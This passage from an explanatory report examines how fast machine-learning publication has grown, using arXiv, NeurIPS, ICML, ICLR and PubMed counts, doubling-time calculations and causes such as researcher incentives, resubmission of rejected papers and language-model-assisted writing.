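# The growth of machine-learning publication and the field's capacity to review, read and synthesise it

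## How machine-learning papers are published and what the counts measure

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get better at a task by learning from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, developed from this field. Machine-learning researchers report most of their work in short papers, and the number of papers has grown much faster than the time people have to review and read them.

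How much the growth in publication matters depends on what happens to a paper after its authors finish it. Reviewers judge it, some colleagues read it, later papers cite it, and someone may eventually combine its result with those of other papers. Three running totals help to measure the growth itself. They come from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers; NeurIPS, a conference; and PubMed, an index of the biomedical literature, included here as a comparison from an older and larger field. The totals measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

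### From preprint to conference

Authors usually post a paper on arXiv before anyone outside the team has reviewed it. The physicist Paul Ginsparg set up arXiv in 1991, and it left Cornell University in July 2026 to become an independent nonprofit. Posting is free. In peer review, other specialists read a paper, usually anonymously, and advise on whether it deserves publication. A paper made public before or without peer review is called a preprint.

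arXiv does no peer review. It relies on moderation by some 300 volunteers. Licia Verde, who chairs its Science Advisory Council, told Physics Today (2026) that a submission has to be "something that an editor of a journal would send to a referee". The check is quick. Ralph Wijers, who used to moderate papers in high-energy astrophysics, spent about 30 seconds on each because he could spare no more than half an hour a day, which works out at 60 papers. Other moderators may take longer, but nobody can check a proof or an experiment at anything like that speed, and arXiv does not ask them to.

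Around the same time, the authors send an anonymous copy to a conference. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, first met in 1987 and is now one of the field's three big general conferences, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) limits the main text to nine pages and forbids it from revealing who wrote it. A public preprint with the authors' names on it does not disqualify the paper, and NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for one. The organisers can reject a paper without full review (a desk rejection) if it breaks the anonymity or length rules, or if the authors have the same work under review at another conference or journal.

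Papers that get past this point go to about three volunteer reviewers each. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to handle, and the organisers use the bids to match people to papers. Each reviewer writes an assessment, rates the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. The NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for the Evaluations & Datasets track, which follows the main track's calendar, gave reviewers from 29 May to 25 June 2026 for all this. A further week in July went to emergency reviews for papers whose reviewers had not submitted them.

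An area chair, a senior volunteer who oversees the reviewers for a batch of papers, then reads the paper and its reviews and tells the authors which objections matter most. The authors answer in writing, with up to 10,000 characters per review. They may report new results but may not upload a revised paper. The reviewers and area chair discuss the answers, first with the authors and then without them. The area chair then recommends acceptance or rejection. A senior area chair, responsible for about ten area chairs, tries to keep their standards consistent, and the program chairs, who run the process, help settle the difficult cases.

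If a conference accepts a paper, the authors get a tenth page for the final version, and one of them normally has to present the work in person. If the conference rejects it, they usually improve the paper and submit it to the next conference, where new reviewers start from scratch. NeurIPS tells reviewers who have seen a paper elsewhere not to assume that it is unchanged, and asks them not to look for its earlier reviews.

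### Why conferences and not journals

In machine learning, as in much of computer science, research is usually published as a conference paper, whereas in medicine a conference talk usually previews a journal article. The leading machine-learning conferences review full papers and publish them in permanent proceedings, and hiring committees give an acceptance there as much weight as other fields give to publication in a good journal.

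The usual explanation for publishing at conferences rather than in journals is speed. A paper submitted to NeurIPS in May gets a decision by about September, on a date the authors know in advance. A journal may take a year over several rounds of revision, and by then a rival group may have published the same idea or the method may be out of date. Conferences also provide an audience. The field's respected journals review papers on a rolling schedule, but some of the papers they accept are also presented at conferences. NeurIPS gave places at its 2026 conference to 88 papers that journals had already accepted, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, so that the work would get more visibility (NeurIPS, 2026, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track*).

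The fixed conference calendar leaves no time to return a paper for major revisions and review it again. If a conference rejects a paper and an improved version goes to the next one, the same work is therefore counted as two submissions, whereas a paper that undergoes major revisions at a journal normally remains one.

### Citation and synthesis

Researchers can cite a paper as soon as it is public, whether or not a conference has accepted it. In a citation network, each point is a paper and each arrow is a citation from one paper to another. The arrows nearly always point to earlier papers, and dense clusters of them show which groups of papers draw on each other.

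Synthesis means combining the results of many papers into a statement of what the field knows, how firmly it knows it, and where results conflict. Someone synthesising a hundred papers on a training method, rather than just listing them, might conclude that the method helps small models, that its effect on large ones is unclear, and that the two most careful experiments disagree.

### What each count contains

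At NeurIPS, a "submission" is a paper put forward for acceptance, and most are rejected, whereas at arXiv it is a paper that moderators have already let through. arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page lists 2,980,812 submissions as of 12 March 2026, excluding 156 articles that arXiv has deleted and 2,431 that it took over from elsewhere. Adding back the 2,431 gives exactly the number of articles available to readers, so the total cannot include papers that moderators declined.

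That total also covers far more than machine learning. arXiv serves eight subject areas, including physics, mathematics, economics and quantitative biology, which adopted the site at different rates. High-energy physicists already circulated preprints before the site existed, and they seem to have been posting nearly everything there by the late 1990s. Mathematicians adopted it in large numbers from about 2002, and computer-science submissions began to climb in 2007. A rise in the total can therefore mean that researchers are writing more papers, or only that more of them are posting their papers.

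A count limited to one subject can be too low or too high. In arXiv's *Category Taxonomy*, the artificial intelligence category excludes machine learning, computer vision, robotics and language processing, which have their own categories, so a count of "AI papers" based on that category alone misses much of the field. Cross-listing can inflate a count. arXiv's help page *Crosslisting articles* describes how authors can also list a paper in a second category if they think it will interest readers there. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* for computer science show 136,823 articles and, separately, 15,395 cross-lists, which would make the total 11 per cent larger if included. Including them is reasonable when estimating how many papers a computer scientist might find relevant, but adding up several subjects this way counts the same papers more than once.

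Revisions should not affect the arXiv count. The *Submission Guidelines* tell authors to replace a paper when they correct it, not to submit it again. Under *Submission Version Availability*, the submitted, revised, accepted and published versions of a paper all share one identifier. Splitting a paper in two adds one to the count, but merging two papers does not reduce it, because arXiv marks the leftover paper as withdrawn and keeps its record.

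Analysts can still miscount papers by using the wrong date. An arXiv record carries the dates of its first and latest versions. The economist paulgp, in *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, warned that it is easy to index papers by the later date without noticing. A 2023 paper revised last month then counts as last month's paper. This error moves papers from earlier years into recent ones, so it produces an apparent surge even when authors are posting at a constant rate.

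NeurIPS figures depend on which tracks they cover and when the papers were counted. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) explains that three tracks filled the main conference's poster sessions that year: the main program, datasets and benchmarks, and position papers. Each had its own chairs, committee and criteria. A series that covers the main track in one year and all the tracks in the next will jump because its coverage changed. Timing matters because authors register an abstract before they upload the paper, some never upload one, and others withdraw later. The most useful figure is the number of valid submissions, meaning the papers that a conference sends into review after it has removed incomplete and withdrawn entries. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted papers divided by valid submissions. The journal papers in the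 2026 programme belong in neither number, since they did not compete for acceptance.

PubMed counts records in a catalogue. The US National Library of Medicine, or NLM, has offered it since 1996, and a record often links to an article whose full text sits elsewhere. Journals cannot apply to PubMed directly. As NLM tells publishers, they have to win a place in one of the three databases that feed it:

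- MEDLINE, the largest, holds citations and abstracts from more than 5,200 journals.
- PubMed Central archives the full text of articles.
- Bookshelf does the same for books.

In December 2023 PubMed held more than 37 million records, about 31 million of them from MEDLINE. The rest include records for articles on subjects such as plate tectonics and astrophysics, which are included because they appeared in general science journals that also publish biology. Others are for books, some of which also have a record for each chapter.

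The PubMed total can rise without any new research. When NLM selects a journal for MEDLINE, PubMed can also add the journal's earlier citations, if the publisher supplies them electronically. The inclusion rules have changed as well. In June 2020 NLM began a pilot that added preprints on COVID-19 from research supported by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on 30 January 2023 it extended the pilot to NIH-supported preprints on any subject. The first phase added just over 3,300 preprints, according to the Becker Medical Library at Washington University in St. Louis, which is far too few to change the overall trend. But arXiv is one of the four eligible preprint servers, so the arXiv and PubMed counts now overlap a little. PubMed also keeps separate records for a preprint and the journal article that follows, although NLM links the two and offers a search filter that excludes preprints.

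NLM also deletes records from PubMed, mostly duplicates, according to *About Pubservatory*, the German library ZB MED's guide to its tool for tracking PubMed's weekly changes. The count for a given year can therefore depend on when someone looked it up.

### One paper in three counts

Suppose a team develops a method for reading chest X-rays. In May it posts a paper on arXiv under computer vision, with a cross-listing to machine learning, and submits it to NeurIPS, which rejects it in September. The team runs more experiments and submits the paper to ICML in January, but ICML rejects it in the spring. The team rewrites the introduction and resubmits the paper in May to NeurIPS, which accepts it. The team updates the arXiv version at each step.

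| Step | arXiv, new submissions | NeurIPS, valid submissions | PubMed, records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, May: posts the preprint | 1 | 0 | 0, or 1 with NIH support |
| Year 1, May: submits to NeurIPS, which rejects it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Year 2, January: revises and submits to ICML, which rejects it | 0 | 0 (ICML counts 1) | 0 |
| Year 2, May: revises and submits to NeurIPS, which accepts it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
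| Year 2, autumn: publishes the final version | 0 | 0 | 0, or 1 if NIH-funded authors deposit the manuscript |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 0 to 2 |

A team might post a paper on arXiv and submit it to NeurIPS in two different years and to ICML once. NeurIPS would count two submissions, and three conference committees would produce about nine reviews in total. arXiv would count the paper once, in the month the team first posted it, even if it appeared in two category listings and had perhaps four versions. PubMed might never list it, since most machine-learning papers have no connection with the NIH.

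Dividing the NeurIPS count by the arXiv count would therefore not give the share of preprints that go to the conference. Similarly, a conference's acceptance rate does not give the share of submitted papers that are eventually published. This paper counts as one rejection and one acceptance at NeurIPS and one rejection at ICML, although it was eventually published. When a conference accepts one submission in four, many of the rejected papers will be under review elsewhere within months and may still be published.

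## Annual counts for arXiv, NeurIPS and PubMed

Between 2016 and 2026 the number of papers submitted to NeurIPS rose almost thirteenfold, from 2,425 to 30,709. arXiv received about four times as many papers in September 2026 as in September 2016. The biomedical literature grew much more slowly. The US National Library of Medicine's yearly additions to MEDLINE, the largest part of PubMed, rose by a little over half between 2005 and 2020.

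The table gives NeurIPS figures for every year since 2015 and at wider intervals before that. The arXiv and MEDLINE columns give round numbers for every fifth year.

| Year | NeurIPS, submissions | NeurIPS, accepted | arXiv, new submissions | MEDLINE, records added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | – | 90 | – | – |
| 1990 | – | 143 | – | – |
| 1995 | – | 152 | 13,000 | – |
| 2000 | – | 152 | 31,000 | – |
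| 2005 | 822 | 207 | 47,000 | 610,000 |
| 2010 | 1,219 | – | 70,000 | 700,000 |
| 2015 | 1,838 | 403 | 105,000 | 810,000 |
| 2016 | 2,425 | 568 | – | – |
| 2017 | 3,240 | 691 | – | – |
| 2018 | 4,856 | 1,009 | – | – |
| 2019 | 6,743 | 1,427 | – | – |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 1,899 | 178,000 | 950,000 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | – | – |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 2,671 | – | – |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 3,218 | – | – |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 4,035 | – | – |
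| 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 288,000 | – |
| 2026 | 30,709 | 7,896 | – | – |

The NeurIPS figures up to 2024 come from Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics. Its submission totals match those from NeurIPS for 2020 and from RIKEN AIP (2024), a Japanese AI research centre, for 2024. The 2025 figures are from a fact sheet by NeurIPS (2025). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports 30,709 submissions for 2026.

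Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, counted 7,896 main-track papers accepted in 2026 on OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's reviewing. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a RIKEN AIP announcement for 7,900, which may be rounded. The acceptance rate is 25.7 per cent with either count.

The arXiv column uses arXiv's own yearly totals up to 2020. The 2025 figure is estimated as twelve times the monthly average of roughly 24,000 that Physics Today reported around the start of 2026. The MEDLINE column uses the National Library of Medicine's production statistics, which cover fiscal years.

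### Submissions and acceptances at NeurIPS

NeurIPS accepted 90 papers in 1987 and between 127 and 158 a year through the 1990s. Interest in the field may still have grown during that decade, because the organisers decide how many papers to accept. Paper Copilot's submission counts begin in 2001, when NeurIPS received 650 papers and accepted 197, about 30 per cent. By 2020 the acceptance rate had fallen to 20 per cent.

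NeurIPS submissions fell by 4 per cent in 2021, but the conference accepted 23 per cent more papers than in 2020. It has accepted about a quarter of submissions ever since. Accepted papers therefore multiplied by 4.2 between 2020 and 2026, while submissions multiplied by 3.2. Submissions better measure the reviewers' workload, while accepted papers are closer to what a researcher might try to read.

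NeurIPS accepted 3,218 papers in 2023, more than the 2,920 accepted at its first 19 conferences (1987 to 2005) combined.

The NeurIPS fact sheet lists 5,231 attendees in 2016 and about 26,400 registrants in 2025, a fivefold rise, while submissions rose ninefold. Registrants include people who follow the conference online, and many have no paper there, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the field. Still, they suggest that the number of papers has grown faster than the number of people interested in them.

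### arXiv and its AI category

From 2000 to 2015, the number of papers submitted to arXiv each year rose by about 50 per cent every five years. Growth was faster in the 1990s, when whole disciplines were still adopting the site, and it has also been faster since 2015. arXiv received its millionth paper at the end of 2014 and its two-millionth in January 2022. On 12 March 2026, the running total on *Monthly Submissions* was 19,188 short of three million, which is less than a month's submissions, so the third million will have taken a little over four years.

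Submissions to arXiv have grown much faster since 2024. They rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, an announcement on arXiv's blog (Boboris, 2026). Comparing the same month in each year removes seasonal effects.

Most of the doubling since 2024 seems to have happened in 2026. The monthly average of 24,000 around the turn of the year was only about 17 per cent above the September 2024 figure, and the September 2026 figure was 68 per cent above that average. An average and a single month are not strictly comparable, but seasonal variation is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

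arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4 per cent more than in September, but October has an extra day, and the daily average rose only about 1 per cent, from 1,345 papers to 1,360. arXiv also began limiting each person to two submissions a month in October, so the small rise in the daily average may not reflect how much researchers were writing.

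Machine learning's share of arXiv's growth is harder to establish. The 136,823 computer-science articles of 2025 made up a little under half of the year's estimated total, but computer science includes many subjects besides AI. Within computer science, arXiv has separate categories for machine learning (cs.LG) and artificial intelligence (cs.AI). Avasthi (2026), in a critique of arXiv's new limit, noted that submissions to cs.AI grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026. 闻 (2026), reporting for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gave the same figure and added that submissions across arXiv had roughly doubled.

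Submissions to arXiv as a whole, including cs.AI, grew by a factor of 1.96, so the other categories together must have grown by less. Suppose cs.AI received 5 per cent of all submissions in September 2024, or about 1,000 papers. A sixfold rise would bring it to about 6,200, leaving 34,200 for everything else, which is 75 per cent more than two years earlier. Most of the additional papers would then have come from outside cs.AI. If cs.AI's starting share was larger, the other categories would have grown more slowly.

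A sixfold rise in cs.AI does not mean that AI research grew sixfold. Authors choose a category when they submit, and a paper about a language model could reasonably go under artificial intelligence, machine learning (cs.LG) or language processing. If authors who once chose cs.LG now choose cs.AI, the cs.AI count rises even if the field produces no more papers. A combined count of the neighbouring categories would avoid this problem.

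### PubMed

Biomedicine has a far larger literature than machine learning, and it has grown more steadily. The National Library of Medicine added about 610,000 records to MEDLINE in 2005, 700,000 in 2010, 810,000 in 2015 and 950,000 in 2020. These figures probably understate the growth in what biomedical researchers write, because MEDLINE covers only selected journals. PubMed as a whole grew by roughly 1.5 million records a year between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023.

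Biomedicine still grew more in absolute terms. MEDLINE's yearly additions rose by about 140,000 between 2015 and 2020, while NeurIPS submissions rose by 7,629. But biomedicine, with several hundred thousand papers a year, already has thousands of journals and many researchers to review for them. Most of machine learning's growth has gone to a few conferences, which have had to multiply in size within a few years.

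### Doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal period. If a conference receives 10 per cent more papers each year, it gets 100 more after a year with 1,000 papers and 1,000 more after a year with 10,000. A quantity growing exponentially also has a constant doubling time, which is how long it takes to double at its current growth rate.

Two counts are enough to estimate it. Let N₁ be the earlier count, N₂ the later one and t the number of years between them. If the quantity doubles every T years, it doubles t/T times over the period, so

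N₂/N₁ = 2^(t/T).

Taking natural logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁).

arXiv's September count rose from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024, a ratio of 2.084 over eight years. The doubling time at that rate is 8 × ln 2 / ln 2.084, or about seven and a half years. From 2024 to 2026 the ratio is 1.962, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years.

The formula gives a doubling time for any two counts, even if the growth between them was not exponential. Exponential growth would produce the same doubling time in every period, but the doubling times for NeurIPS and arXiv differ between periods.

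| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, submissions | 2001–2016 | 9% | 7.9 years |
| NeurIPS, submissions | 2016–2020 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| NeurIPS, submissions | 2020–2025 | 18% | 4.2 years |
| NeurIPS, submissions | 2025–2026 | 42% | 2.0 years |
| arXiv, September submissions | 2016–2024 | 10% | 7.6 years |
| arXiv, September submissions | 2024–2026 | 40% | 2.1 years |

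An exponential curve drawn through the NeurIPS submission counts for 2016 and 2026 has a doubling time of 2.7 years, but it fits the years in between poorly. The conference received 9,467 submissions in 2020, compared with about 6,700 on the curve, and 12,345 in 2023, compared with about 14,300. Submissions grew faster than the curve at first, then more slowly, and have since caught up with it.

NeurIPS submissions fell in 2021, then rose by 14 per cent in 2022, 19 per cent in 2023, 27 per cent in 2024, 38 per cent in 2025 and 42 per cent in 2026. Because the percentage increase has risen every year, rather than staying constant as it would under exponential growth, submissions have grown faster than exponentially since 2021.

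The estimate for 2025–2026 is less reliable than the others because it covers a single year. If the 2026 count were 5 per cent lower, perhaps because the organisers had removed incomplete papers at a different stage, the doubling time would be 2.3 years instead of 2.0. The same change would lengthen the ten-year estimate by only about three weeks.

### ICML and ICLR

NeurIPS is the largest of the three main conferences, but in 2026 it grew the least. ICLR's submissions rose by 68 per cent, from 11,603 to 19,525, according to a fact sheet by ICLR (2026). ICML's roughly doubled. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* gives 12,107 submissions for 2025, and a fact sheet by ICML (2026) gives 24,661 for 2026. ICML's submissions had grown by only 25 per cent the year before, from the 9,653 listed in Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview*.

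Together, the three conferences received about 45,300 submissions in 2025 and 74,900 in 2026, an increase of 65 per cent. These totals count some papers two or three times, since a rejected paper can be submitted to the next conference. Accepted papers are counted only once, because there is no reason to resubmit them. Their number also rose, from about 12,250 in 2025 to 19,800 in 2026, an increase of 62 per cent.

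At least two other totals for ICML 2026 have been published. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), dated 7 May, gives 26,600 valid submissions. On 12 May, RIKEN AIP (2026) reported 23,918 submissions and 6,352 accepted papers. Two of *Rejoinder*'s authors held posts in the ICML 2026 organisation, so 26,600 is unlikely to be a simple mistake.

The most likely explanation is that the totals come from different stages of the review process, since papers drop out throughout. A loss of about 2,700 papers, or about 10 per cent, would account for the difference between 26,600 and 23,918.

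The official total of 24,661 submissions may differ for another reason, namely that it includes a separate track, such as the one for position papers. ICML reports 743 more submissions than RIKEN AIP and 200 more accepted papers (6,552 against 6,352), which would fit a track with an acceptance rate of 27 per cent. Sokolov and Kogan also found 6,352 accepted papers when they counted only the main track. However, ICML's fact sheet labels the 24,661 as main-track submissions.

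Submissions to ICML grew by between 98 and 120 per cent in a year, depending on which of the three totals is right. All three exceed the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025. Su and colleagues remarked that ICML had never before overtaken the preceding NeurIPS, which it did this time after about half a year's growth.

ICLR's figures show how much a conference's acceptance rate depends on the stage at which submissions are counted. According to its retrospective on the 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions. The organisers rejected 779 of them without full review, authors withdrew 5,042, and 13,763 received a decision. (These add up to 59 more than the total, so a few papers probably fall into two groups.) ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4 per cent of the valid submissions but 39 per cent of the papers that received a decision. A conference that switched from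 the larger denominator to the smaller one would appear to have become much less selective.

In early October 2026, Hiemstra (2026) posted that ICLR 2027 had received 60,000 submissions, and shared a screenshot of another researcher's post saying that this was more than all earlier ICLR conferences combined. The table in the screenshot ends with 55,972 for 2026, which must be the running total since 2013, because ICLR's own figure for 2026 alone is 19,525. Arbuzov and colleagues, citing a *Nature* news story of 13 October, write that submissions "look set to exceed 60,000".

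This is a threefold increase in one year, but the 60,000 is an early figure and the 19,525 counts only valid submissions, so the final number for 2027 will probably be lower. Even if a third of the 2027 entries were incomplete or broke the rules, the remaining 40,000 would be twice the 2026 total. Resubmissions from NeurIPS cannot explain the jump, because NeurIPS rejected only about 6,500 more papers in 2026 (about 22,800) than in 2025 (about 16,300).

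### Compared with science as a whole

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made exponential growth a standard description of science in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He found that the numbers of scientists and publications had doubled every 10 to 15 years for about three centuries. A broad count that included minor work gave a doubling time of about 10 years, a more selective count gave 15, and a count limited to work of very high quality gave about 20.

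Between 2020 and 2026, NeurIPS submissions doubled every 3.5 years on average and accepted papers every 2.9 years, so the more selective count grew faster, contrary to the pattern Price described. This does not refute Price, because a conference that accepts a fixed share of its submissions is not holding papers to a fixed standard of quality. For the same reason, the number of accepted papers cannot show whether the amount of very good work is growing as fast as the total.

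Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz updated Price's estimate in *Growth rates of modern science* (2021). They combined publication counts from four databases (Web of Science, Scopus, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic) to estimate growth since the beginnings of modern science. Overall, publications grew by 4.1 per cent a year, doubling every 17.3 years. Models that divided the period into four or five segments, each with its own growth rate, fitted best, and the breaks between segments lined up with events such as industrialisation and the Second World War.

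From 2005 to 2020, additions to MEDLINE grew with a doubling time of between 23 and 24 years, somewhat more slowly than science as a whole. For AI, Mario Krenn and colleagues counted monthly arXiv papers in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, neural and evolutionary computing, and the machine-learning section of statistics) in a 2023 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper on forecasting AI research. The number doubled about every 23 months, nine times as fast as science doubles at its long-run growth rate of 4.1 per cent a year. At these rates, the number of papers published each year would grow over ten years by a factor of about 1.5 for science as a whole and 37 for AI.

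Krenn and colleagues combined neighbouring arXiv categories, so authors moving between them did not affect the count, but researchers who started using arXiv for the first time did increase it. NeurIPS submissions, which do not depend on arXiv's popularity, doubled only every 4.9 years between 2001 and 2020. Part of arXiv's faster growth therefore likely reflects AI researchers adopting the site. From 2016 to 2020, however, NeurIPS submissions doubled about every two years, nearly as fast as the arXiv papers, so the 23-month doubling time seems a fair description of the field in those years.

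Price did not expect exponential growth to last. He calculated that if science grew another hundredfold, there would be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. Growth has to slow at some point, bending the curve into an S shape known as a logistic curve, but it is hard to tell when the slowdown has begun. In 2020, extending the previous four years of NeurIPS growth would have predicted about 73,000 submissions for 2026, more than twice the actual number. Submissions fell in 2021, which could have been mistaken for the conference reaching its limit, but they have more than tripled since.

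## Why the number of submissions keeps rising

The number of papers submitted each year depends on how many researchers there are, how many new papers each of them writes, and how often they resubmit rejected papers. These factors multiply, so if each rose by half, submissions would more than triple. Language models contribute through all three. They can help a newcomer produce a first paper, let an established researcher write more, and shorten the work of revising a rejected paper. But they cannot explain earlier growth, such as the near quadrupling of NeurIPS submissions between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

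### More researchers, and more papers from each

*Position* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI conferences have become unsustainable, compares AI with other areas of computer science from 2015 to 2024. It uses CSRankings, a public dataset of what computer-science professors publish at leading conferences. Professors who publish in several areas are divided among them, so someone active in both AI and theory counts as half a professor in each.

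By this measure, the number of AI professors nearly doubled over the decade, while the numbers in theory, systems and interdisciplinary computing changed much less. Papers per AI professor also doubled, to more than 4.5 a year, over twice the rate elsewhere in computer science. Together, these increases imply almost four times as many AI papers.

The count of AI professors can rise without any university hiring anyone, because a theorist whose students take up language models counts as half an AI professor. The counts for theory and systems fell between 2023 and 2024, and Chen and colleagues suspect that researchers are leaving those areas for AI. The figure for output per professor leaves PhD students and company researchers out of the denominator. If a professor's group grows from five students to ten, and each student writes as much as before, the professor's papers double although nobody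 has become more productive. Output per author has therefore probably risen less than output per professor.

As a rough check, the number of NeurIPS submissions per participant rose by only about three-quarters between 2016 and 2025.

Some of the growth may come from researchers splitting the same work into more papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, complained of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. Splitting a project into three papers triples its authors' paper count and roughly triples the reviewing.

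### What an acceptance is worth

Authors have good reasons to split their work into several papers. The ICLR organisers, explaining their submission policies for 2027, noted that institutions use acceptances to allocate jobs, tenure and grants. They wrote that as jobs become more competitive, both newcomers and established researchers feel pressure to publish more. Reiter (2026), in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, put a good paper's value to science at a hundred times that of a so-so one, but ten so-so papers count for more on a CV than one good paper.

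Official rankings make acceptances easy to count. The China Computer Federation sorts conferences into classes A, B and C, and puts NeurIPS and ICML in class A. *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (侯, 2026), a report in the newspaper China Science Daily, describes how this affects undergraduates. Many Chinese universities admit their strongest graduates to further study without the usual entrance exam, commonly assessing candidates on grades, prizes, research projects and papers. One student told a prospective supervisor that he wanted a first-author paper for his application. By the time he applied, he had one paper accepted at a class-A conference and two more under review.

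Some publication thresholds are only rumours. Applicants have heard that a doctoral place in Hong Kong requires three class-A papers. Xue Tianfan, who now teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, once heard the same about a leading North American university and made three papers his target. He later learned that his supervisor had never set such a requirement. Because applicants cannot see the real criteria, a rumoured threshold can lead to as many submissions as a real one.

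In October 2026, more than a hundred academics urged their colleagues to stop judging applicants by how many papers they had written. Some students replied that signatories had rejected them, and suspected that those signatories had themselves expected a strong publication record.

The number of such students has also grown. Chinese universities planned 435,000 undergraduate places in computing for 2024, over 40,000 more than the year before. But neither enrolment nor the rewards for publishing changed abruptly in 2025 or 2026, so they explain the long rise in submissions better than its recent acceleration.

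### Resubmission of rejected papers

Suppose authors finish N new papers in each conference cycle. Conferences accept a share p of everything they receive, and authors send a share r of the rejected papers to the next cycle. If S is the total number of submissions in a cycle, conferences reject (1 − p)S papers and r(1 − p)S of them return. Once the total has settled,

S = N + r(1 − p)S,

and solving for S gives

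S = N / (1 − r(1 − p)).

The table shows S/N, the number of submissions for each new paper. The values of r are illustrative. The 25 per cent acceptance rate is close to that of NeurIPS. The higher rate comes from *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), which found that ICLR accepted 32 per cent of the papers it reviewed for 2025. Authors withdrew another 25 per cent, which count as rejected in the formula because they too can be resubmitted.

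| Share of rejected papers resubmitted (r) | p = 0.25 | p = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Measuring r is difficult because most conferences keep rejected papers confidential. Counting the rejected papers that eventually appear somewhere is easier. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) traced the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 by searching for similar titles with the same contact author. It found 246 of them (19 per cent) in the nine conferences and journals that had each published at least ten. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) followed 24,900 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2025 and found that about 29 per cent reappeared on arXiv or in an indexed conference or journal.

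These percentages are lower than r, since a paper can return and fail again. Let F be the share of rejected papers that a conference eventually accepts. A rejected paper returns with probability r. It then either gets in, with probability p, or is back where it started, so F = r(p + (1 − p)F). Rearranging gives

r = F / (p + (1 − p)F).

If 25% of submissions are accepted, the 2014 figure implies that about 50% of rejected papers are resubmitted, and the ICLR figure implies about 60%. At those rates, each new paper leads to an average of between 1.6 and 1.9 submissions.

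These estimates are rough. Both searches will have missed papers whose titles changed, and the most recent ICLR rejections have had little time to reappear, so r could be higher, but the ICLR figure also includes papers that only went on arXiv. Returning papers may also do better than new ones. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) found that ICLR accepted a larger share of papers that had been online for more than three months, many of which another conference had probably rejected. If returning papers do better, fewer resubmissions would produce the same number of eventual acceptances.

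*Science Utopia* (2026) reports higher figures, but they come from a simulation in which language models act as researchers. The simulated researchers resubmitted 82 to 84 per cent of rejected papers, which raised submissions to between 2.6 and 2.8 times the number of new papers.

Resubmission makes the total larger, but it cannot make the total grow faster than the number of new papers if the acceptance and resubmission rates stay constant. It does delay the effect of a surge, so submissions can keep rising after the number of new papers levels off. If conferences accept 25% of submissions and 80% of rejected papers are resubmitted, a steady 100 new papers a cycle leads to 250 submissions a cycle. If new papers then double to 200 and stay at that level, submissions rise to 350, then 410, then 446, and approach 500 only after several more cycles.

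Resubmission could have driven the recent acceleration only if conferences had become more selective or authors more persistent. Chen and colleagues point to rejections at NeurIPS, which have grown much faster than acceptances in absolute numbers but more slowly in percentage terms. Between 2020 and 2024, rejected papers increased by 54 per cent and accepted papers by 112 per cent.

Authors may well have become more likely to resubmit rejected papers. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) describes a possible vicious circle, in which overloaded reviewers write worse reviews and authors respond by resubmitting more. But even a jump in r from 0.6 to 0.8 would eventually have raised submissions by only 38 per cent, while the combined total for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rose by 65 per cent in 2026 alone. Resubmission also cannot explain the near-doubling of arXiv submissions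 since 2024, because arXiv counts a paper only once however many conferences reject it.

### Output after authors adopt language models

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) compared researchers' output before and after they began writing with a language model. It used 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for social science).

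To recognise AI-assisted text, researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the rewrites and the originals. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the month of their first abstract that looked sufficiently like a rewrite. Adopters then posted 36.2 per cent more papers on arXiv, 52.9 per cent more on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted AI.

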